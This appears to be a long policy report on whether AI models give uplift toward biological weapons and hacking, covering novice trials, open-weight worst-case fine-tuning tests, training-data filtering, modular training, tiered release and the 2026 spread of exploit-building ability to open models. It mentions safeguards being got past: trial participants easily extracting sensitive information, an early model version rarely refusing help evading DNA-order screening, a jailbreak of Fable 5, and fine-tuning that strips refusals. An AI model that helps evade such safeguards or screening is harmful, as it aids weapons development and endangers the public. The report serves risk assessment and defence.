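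In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) precautions, which included tighter security for the weights and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had reserved this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. In one of its trials, people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Such trials were small, with 8 to 10 participants.

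Anthropic said in its *System card* (2025), the report that accompanied Opus 4, that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and it later described the decision as precautionary. OpenAI reasoned similarly that July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biology, its label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could do so.

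It is reasonable for a developer to act on such doubts, because it can adjust its filters later and would lose only some customers if it were wrong. But the two decisions are better evidence of the tests' limits than of what a terrorist could do, so they are less useful for estimating the risk.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which does not sell models, reported at the end of 2025 that AI made people without expertise nearly five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. It also found that models outperformed biologists with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. These results were consistent with the companies' own, but they also concerned advice rather than laboratory work by beginners.

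### Beginners at computers and in the laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 compared beginners who had AI models from mid-2025 with beginners who had only the internet, and found very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on eight sets of problems that could be solved at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, using AI for some and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

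Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also completed four of the problem sets, and beginners with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90 percent said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Some participants had experience in testing AI models, and a few found questions from two of the public tests posted online. These flaws could have distorted the size of the effect but are unlikely to explain all of it.

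*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which was run by Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and let about half of them, chosen at random, use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The others had the ordinary internet, including YouTube. All the participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Their only training was in safety rules and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

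The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about 2.6.

Smaller measures mostly favored AI:

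- In growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the improvement on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

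The pooled estimate deserves some caution because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of models' refusals, makes the same point about failure rates in both groups.

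An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025), was similarly inconclusive. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein fragment. There were about ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Hong and colleagues' trial is more relevant to open weights than most of the planning studies of 2024, because its participants used models without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests, much as someone with a downloaded model would. It therefore gives a rough idea of how much an open-weight model of the same ability could have helped a beginner in 2025, at least over eight weeks of laboratory work. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up the laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project.

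### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Critics could reasonably read the laboratory result as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the barrier. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn more from watching a procedure than from reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI lost confidence in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

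A reanalysis in November 2026 complicated that reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported work by SecureBio and RAND on the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the task of assembling pieces of DNA, where participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method before doing anything by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they requested. Many had requested several others too, and used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded:

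success among those first counted as choosing correctly = 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21 percent

success among those who really did = 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 percent

Nearly half of those 56 therefore failed before manual skill mattered, often because the models had given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers think a new trial might find more uplift.

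That is a reasonable forecast, but the 41 percent figure is probably too high for beginners in general, because people who spotted the right pieces despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, more than half of them failed. As of early December 2026, apparently no public trial had repeated the laboratory experiment with newer models.

### Why the results point different ways

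| Evidence | What it measured | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answers to expert questions | 44 percent (o3 alone) | 22 percent (virologists) |
| Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | A written plan | 63 percent | 25 percent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Beginners' accuracy at a computer | 4.16 times as high | |
| Hong and colleagues | Beginners finishing three laboratory tasks | 5.2 percent | 6.6 percent |

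The apparent effect of AI shrinks as the task gets closer to making something. Part of the reason is that models are given good questions in tests, whereas beginners have to think of their own. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners who were using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. Experts can also recognize wrong answers that beginners often follow. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices for this reason. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biological fields, but the researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, the only task they analyzed this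 way. Neither laboratory trial tested experts.

Models also have weaknesses that standard tests miss. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three biology tasks that require programming, including writing instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, though the agents did less well when a task called for new reasoning instead of published methods. *LabBench* (2026) tests a different skill, choosing what to do after an ambiguous result. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, who work at a startup that hopes to improve such agents, gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next experiment. The best two met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. Agents often did better with a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had the knowledge but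 failed to recognize when to apply it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a related criticism of older tests, which use charts and images from scientific papers that look much tidier than raw results.

Arithmetic explains some of the gap as well. Suppose a project has five stages, that a beginner has a 50 percent chance at each, and that the chances are independent (all invented assumptions). The chance of finishing is:

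0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

If AI raises the success rate of one stage, such as planning, to 95 percent and leaves the rest unchanged, the chance of finishing rises only to about 6 percent. A study of planning would show a large improvement, but a laboratory trial of ordinary size would probably miss the change in how many people finish. If AI instead raises every stage from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of finishing becomes 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Small gains at many stages can matter more than a large gain at one, so few people finishing the laboratory trial is not enough reason to dismiss its results for individual stages.

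Before the results came out, specialists and forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. One of the trial's organizers wrote in reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the outcome led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The organizer also warned that a trial measures both the model and its users, who may be slow to learn to use it well.

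Uplift measured in a trial still has to be converted into a probability of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. That makes sense if many outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who are already skilled. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* recommends combining such estimates with the judgment of security specialists. It considers only lone actors and very small groups who might cause an epidemic, and says that anthrax and state programs need separate analysis.

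Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. METR's author proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests can be trusted. Developers would prepare safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. This works for closed models because a company can tighten its filters after a bad result. The author acknowledges that it does not work for releases that cannot be reversed, which include every release of open weights.

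### Thresholds at the end of 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons risk. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, one of its strongest models in 2026, Anthropic judged with "some uncertainty" that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. It had called the same judgment "much less clear" for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if someone removed its safeguards.

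The evidence on experts is stronger than the evidence on beginners, but it still concerns written work. In a trial of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorate-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. In an exercise on catastrophic scenarios, however, no participant wrote a plan that graders judged both highly improved by the model and credibly executable, according to a summary in *CB Threat Models*. The model tended to overcomplicate designs and was poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. Outsiders would struggle to repeat these assessments on the next model, open or closed, because the tests depend heavily on people and MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, identified no new automated test for CB-2 after May 2026.

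SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, found that OpenAI's newest model showed mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. More worryingly, an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio had four days between getting access and delivering its first findings, which was enough to catch this fault but far too short for a laboratory trial. OpenAI's own tests are moving toward practical work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model ran part of a laboratory workflow in simulation, using harmless organisms.

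Safeguards against these abilities also hinder legitimate science. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had reduced its biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many innocent requests. The company still blocked sensitive work such as virology. A virologist working on vaccines asks many of the same questions as one working on a weapon, so no filter can separate them perfectly.

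### Does biology favor attackers?

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that weaponizing a virus may be quick while defense takes years. He was replying to the open-weights letter's assumption that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He presented this difference in speed as a worry that testing should settle.

The Covid vaccines illustrate the defensive half of the argument. Scientists designed one of the main vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but trials and manufacturing took most of a year, and much of the world waited even longer. A model that designs vaccines faster would shorten a step that took only days.

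The offensive half is less certain. Growing and testing a dangerous virus is also physical work, and the bottlenecks that slow vaccine makers may slow an attacker too. In the laboratory trial, about 94 percent of participants didn't finish even a simplified workflow on a harmless virus, which gives this reply some support. But an attacker doesn't need regulators' approval or billions of doses, and only one attacker has to succeed. Tests before release would settle only half of Amodei's question, because they can show whether a model helps attackers but can't easily show how quickly a country could respond.

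Defenders don't have to wait for a vaccine. Their options work at different points, and some do not require knowing the virus in advance.

**DNA screening.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This can stop an attacker before there is anything to spread, but an attacker can look for the least careful supplier, and much of the screening is voluntary in the United States. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) identified gaps both in screening and in federal rules on risky research. Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* in October 2025 that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past screening software, then helped suppliers repair it. The repaired tools caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. Defenders could patch this flaw in months, somewhat as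 they do in computer security, which is unusual in biology.

Testing sewage and hospital samples for unfamiliar genetic material could reveal an outbreak sooner. If infections double every four days, detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier means catching it five doublings sooner, when there are 1/32 as many cases. The benefit depends on officials acting promptly.

The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to be able to develop vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if it succeeds, a fast-spreading virus could infect many millions of people before a vaccine is ready. Good masks and air-cleaning equipment work against viruses nobody has seen, but governments would have to buy the masks and install the equipment before an attack.

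AI models can help defend against biological weapons by analyzing samples, designing drugs and finding suspicious DNA orders. These uses need laboratories, factories and cooperation from institutions, whereas some harmful uses need only a small team.

Participants in an exercise by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considered an AI-assisted pandemic plausible in the near term and thought existing security systems were not ready for one. But they also found several points at which governments and companies could intervene.

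Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments on DNA. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) notes that such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need, although people still had to build this one, prepare its materials and fix its equipment. The system handled only DNA, not cells or animals. If beginners can eventually hire an automated laboratory to supply the tacit knowledge they lack, the main barrier that critics cite will be weaker, but there will be a new checkpoint because the laboratory's owner can refuse the work.

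### Known cases and the Belfer forecasts

The closest thing to a real case comes from Anthropic's own monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported on operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases involved biological research that could have supported weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The people involved were scientists who had got around the company's regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work.

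*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Volz in *The New York Times*, describes a case from May in which a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful in animals. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Such research can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether the scientists' aims were legitimate. It banned the accounts anyway, because missing a real weapons program could have severe consequences.

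Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than Anthropic's account, which did not establish that anyone was developing a weapon. The cases show that trained scientists with suspicious aims or habits are using leading models. They provide little evidence about beginners and none about how much the models helped. Anthropic could detect the cases only because it runs its models itself.

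No publicly known biological attack has caused mass casualties with AI's help. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its main uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Both arguments are about likelihood, and a much rarer event could still account for most of the expected deaths.

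In a Belfer Center pre-mortem published on October 15, 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues try to make the dispute easier to settle by offering nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur. They also examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute. Confirming the predictions would require an actual attack that matched them and evidence that AI had played a part, not just a better test score, a troubling plan or a banned account.

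A year without an attack does not refute the forecasts, because they concern how an attack would happen. Even after an attack, investigators would have to establish what the attackers had asked an AI system and whether its answers made a difference. They could seek the developer's logs if the model was closed, but if it was open-weight, the only record might be on the attackers' own computers.

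## Attempts to make released weights safe, 2025–2026

A developer can't recall published weights or see what people do with them. This would matter much less if the model couldn't help with mass harm even after someone altered it. The fourth premise in the case for restriction would still be true, but it would give little reason to keep weights private.

Trained refusals can't make released weights safe, because someone determined to modify the model can remove them. Developers have therefore tried to estimate how dangerous a model could become once modified, and to build models that lack the dangerous abilities.

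### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers who published weights used to report mainly how often their models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates describe how a model behaves as released, but not what an attacker could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure what an attacker could do with gpt-oss before releasing it that August. OpenAI trained two versions of the larger gpt-oss model, one to be as capable as possible in biology and the other in hacking. It assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing who still could not have built such a model from scratch. OpenAI kept both versions private.

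OpenAI tested whether either altered version of gpt-oss reached "High", its label for abilities that would significantly increase the risk of severe harm. It compared them with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below that level. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

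The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of its failures, such as mismanaging its time or giving up on promising approaches too soon, had little to do with computer security. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version had reached High.

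OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, an already available open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss, but gpt-oss clearly beat all three on questions about what had gone wrong in real laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to the decision to publish.

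The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's relative danger, because the rival models got no special training and their worst cases were probably more dangerous than the versions tested. But for the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by evading the real model's safeguards. If those safeguards stop some attackers, the comparison understates the danger added by an open model with the same score.

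A worst-case test is also limited by the methods available when it is run. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that more varied training data or better tools might have drawn more out of the model. Attackers can apply newer methods to weights they have already downloaded, so the result is an estimate for August 2025, and later attacks could exceed it.

### Meta's comparison and the moving baseline

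Critics of marginal risk object to this kind of comparison because its baseline changes with every release. It changed even during OpenAI's study. The Moonshot and Alibaba models came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests included only DeepSeek's. gpt-oss also became part of the baseline when it was released.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta compared it with gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines. In chemistry and biology, Code World Model did no better than the others. Meta concluded that publishing it was unlikely to increase the risk meaningfully "beyond the current ecosystem baseline".

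That conclusion is plausible for a fairly small model with these scores. But another company could now cite Code World Model to justify its own release, and this kind of comparison would not show how far open models had moved as a group. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold helps because it doesn't rise when a competitor releases a model.

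Another weakness of Meta's test was that it left out malicious fine-tuning. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but a single expert can post an altered copy of a downloadable model for everybody else to use. Meta called such fine-tuning a valuable direction and said it intended to explore it in future evaluations. It also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice about a hacking challenge without attempting it, possibly because of its safety training. The gpt-oss score that Meta used as a baseline may therefore understate what the model can do.

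OpenAI assumed a rich and skilled attacker and Meta assumed an unskilled one, so their reassurances aren't directly comparable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that, before testing, developers state the skills, money, organization and time they assume an attacker has. This would at least show readers what kind of attacker a model had been tested against.

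Testing can't make a model safer, though. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability. A developer that could only test its model would then have to choose between withholding it and releasing it despite believing it was dangerous.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Removing a model's refusals exposes any dangerous material it learned in training. If it never learned that material, an attacker has to train the model on it, which takes the right texts, some expertise and more computing. Several groups have therefore tried to filter such material out of the training data.

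OpenAI filtered only some hazardous content out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. The two models had about the same level of biology knowledge. This isn't very surprising, since a fact that appears in many documents will usually remain in the data after half of them are removed.

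*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough experiment, in which researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from ordinary data, and others from data automatically filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

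More importantly, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning the missing material when the researchers trained them on as many as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats. By this measure, filtering held up more than ten times as well as existing safeguards that developers add after the main training. This is probably the best published evidence that engineering can weaken the fourth premise, because the protection is in the weights and is copied with them.

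The experiment also showed that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. The scientific papers are still public, and a model that wasn't trained on them may still understand them well. A determined group could also collect the missing texts and train the model on them for longer than the researchers did.

How much protection remains depends on the attacker. A trained virologist would lose little, because they know which papers to supply. The first premise is mainly about beginners, who don't know what is missing. But a model that searches the literature by itself could find part of what they lack, so the protection is weaker when the model has internet access than the fine-tuning results suggest.

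The results of *Deep Ignorance* also may not hold for much larger models, because it tested only small ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the leading open models of 2026, has about 400 times as many weights. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it was allowed to learn.

Filtering also hinders science, because a vaccine researcher who downloads the model finds the same gaps as a terrorist. A closed developer can relax its filters when they obstruct too much legitimate work, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but the publisher of a filtered model can't restore the missing knowledge only for honest users.

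### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of a model close to the frontier by filtering its training data. The launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's model brand, describes the model, K3.1 Pro, as a version of K3 with much more training. During that training the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

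Moonshot then ran an in-house test with recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A model passed a task if it produced a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
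| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5 percent |

Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. Filtering took away 9.5 of them:

share of the gain removed = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17 percent

So about five-sixths of the improvement still reached the public. Maier praised Moonshot for publishing a comparison with and without the filtering, which is rare, but thought the effect was smaller than the announcement suggested.

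Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, but it had not promised a harmless model. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that capability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. By Moonshot's own figures, filtering moved the model from above DeepSeek's to slightly below it. The filtering was therefore a success compared with what people can already download, but much less of one if judged by whether the model can break into computers.

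In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reported an independent test of the filtered model by the UK's AI Security Institute. On three simulated networks, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, a tightly restricted Anthropic model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, noted that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that the testers didn't have to modify it. The result is compatible with Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the frontier. It also shows that a model can still be very capable at hacking after security data is filtered out of its training set.

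Filtering suits biology better than hacking because dangerous biological knowledge is more separate from everything else. Most users, including most scientists, never need to know how to work with a pandemic virus, so a developer can remove that subject without making the model much less useful to them. Hacking is largely ordinary programming used for a hostile purpose. To exploit a flaw, a model must read unfamiliar code, find where it goes wrong, try something and learn from the error. It needs the same skills to repair software. A model without them would be safer, but few programmers would want to use it.

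Moonshot filtered only the data used for later training of an existing model. Filtering from the start, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might have had a bigger effect. Even then, a strong programmer with access to security manuals could probably learn much of the subject, and a strong programming model probably could too.

### Building in removable parts

Both OpenAI and Moonshot had to decide what to leave out of the training data before they could see the finished model. If the filter misses some dangerous documents, the whole model learns from them, and if it removes too much, nobody gets a model with the full range of useful knowledge.

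One alternative is to train on everything and erase the dangerous knowledge afterward, which researchers call unlearning. Özcan and colleagues considered this an important direction but said it was unclear whether the knowledge stays erased when someone retrains the model. Knowledge is normally spread through the whole network, so it is hard to remove completely without damaging something else.

AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, and Anthropic have worked on a method called modular training. Before training begins, the developer sets aside part of the network for a dangerous subject. Ordinary text can change the weights as usual, but text labeled as dangerous changes only the weights in the reserved part. The developer can delete that part after training, which should remove most of the dangerous knowledge.

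*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, tested a method of this kind on a small model trained on Wikipedia. The subject to be removed was biology, a harmless substitute for knowledge about weapons. When some of the labels were wrong, as some always are in very large datasets, the method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. This is probably because the reserved part of the model specializes in biology and so absorbs much of the biology that the labels missed. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as much fine-tuning as after a standard unlearning method.

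The method is attractive in practice because one expensive training run can produce two models. A company could offer the complete model to vetted vaccine laboratories through its own service and publish the one without the reserved part. This would reduce the harm filtering does to science and give companies a commercial reason to adopt the method.

This approach would not remove the other difficulties. A model without its biology part could still read a paper that someone gave it. Hacking knowledge would be as hard to separate from programming knowledge as it is with data filtering. The complete model would also become a valuable target for thieves because it would still contain what the developer had cut from the released version. The published experiment used a model with only about 250 million weights, far fewer than even the models in *Deep Ignorance* had, so it is too early to know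 whether the separation would be as clean in a frontier model.

### Delays and tiers

When engineering can't remove an ability, a developer can still control when and to whom it releases the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls.

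A two-week delay before release can help computer security if the developer gives software makers early access to the model, since they can sometimes find and repair flaws that quickly. But many hospitals and factories need far longer than two weeks to install a repair, and any controls Z.ai strengthened during the delay would protect its own service much better than downloaded copies. In biology, such a short delay would achieve almost nothing unless the tests found a reason not to publish the model at all.

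Delaying a release for a fixed time is also different from setting a condition for it. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months, then published it even though reliable detectors of generated text still did not exist. If a developer doesn't say in advance what result would stop a release, outsiders can't tell whether the tests influenced the decision.

Özcan and colleagues' tiered scheme would supply such conditions. Government safety institutes would set thresholds for danger and publish their testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biological and chemical weapons. The developer would then have to make a documented argument, with evidence, that its model met the standard. The outcome would determine who got access:

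- Most models would remain open to everyone.
- A model above the threshold but valuable to science might go only to verified researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records with approved scientists.
- Other researchers could work with a model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they can experiment without obtaining the weights.
- Some future models might never be safe enough to open at all, which Özcan and colleagues call a natural consequence of a serious policy.

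The scheme is meant to fix an inconsistency. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 precautions. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated R1 with minimal constraints, and it outscored Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4 in biology, but no common standard required anyone to test whether it was.

Downloads for verified researchers are the weakest part of the plan. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA, whose weights leaked in about a week. Once leaked, a model would remain available to every attacker. Sandboxes avoid this risk because the weights never leave the developer's machines. But they are a form of closed access, so supporters of open models would lose the independence they value most.

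The evidence requirement may be even harder to meet. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators in a February 2026 speech that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*). Anthropic admitted the same month that it might soon be difficult or impossible to show with its current methods that a model had not reached its next capability threshold. If regulators demanded proof of safety, they might forbid every capable open model. If they accepted the absence of alarming results, the reliability of their decision would depend heavily on how thoroughly the developer had looked for dangers.

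A tiered system would also have to cover developers in several countries. Özcan and colleagues hope that cooperation among national safety institutes will produce common standards, but acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities and that companies' current efforts are voluntary. A single developer outside the system could publish a comparable model and leave everyone else with the disadvantages of restraint. Filtering and modular training partly avoid this problem because a company can use them and still publish its model, but they protect the public only until someone releases an equally capable model without them.

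## Hacking ability reaches downloadable models, April–October 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at attacking software that the company did not put it on general sale. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with comparable abilities from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

An attacker needs both a flaw in a program and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as copying files or taking over the machine. According to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they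 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In effect, the company was trying to create the adaptation buffer that Toner had recommended.

In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5, again only to vetted organizations, and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards that passed suspicious requests to an older model. On June 12 the Commerce Department put both under export controls, and Anthropic shut off access that evening. Masnick and Gellis, who write the technology blog Techdirt, report that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, prompted the controls. They say Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government to the jailbreak. Fable 5 was back in use by August.

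Z.ai released GLM-5.2 almost immediately afterward. SecureWorld's *Alert* dates the release to June 13, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gives June 16. The earlier date is when subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model, according to *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a large gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos on harder tasks, though some early reports put them roughly level at spotting vulnerabilities. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable version and the official fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI scores the model on 16 abilities, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. The other test is a set of 285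 difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench score (percent) | Puzzles solved (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for these tests, so the scores compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. GLM-5.2's score for building exploits was little more than a third of Mythos Preview's. A later CAISI test put another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 32 percent.

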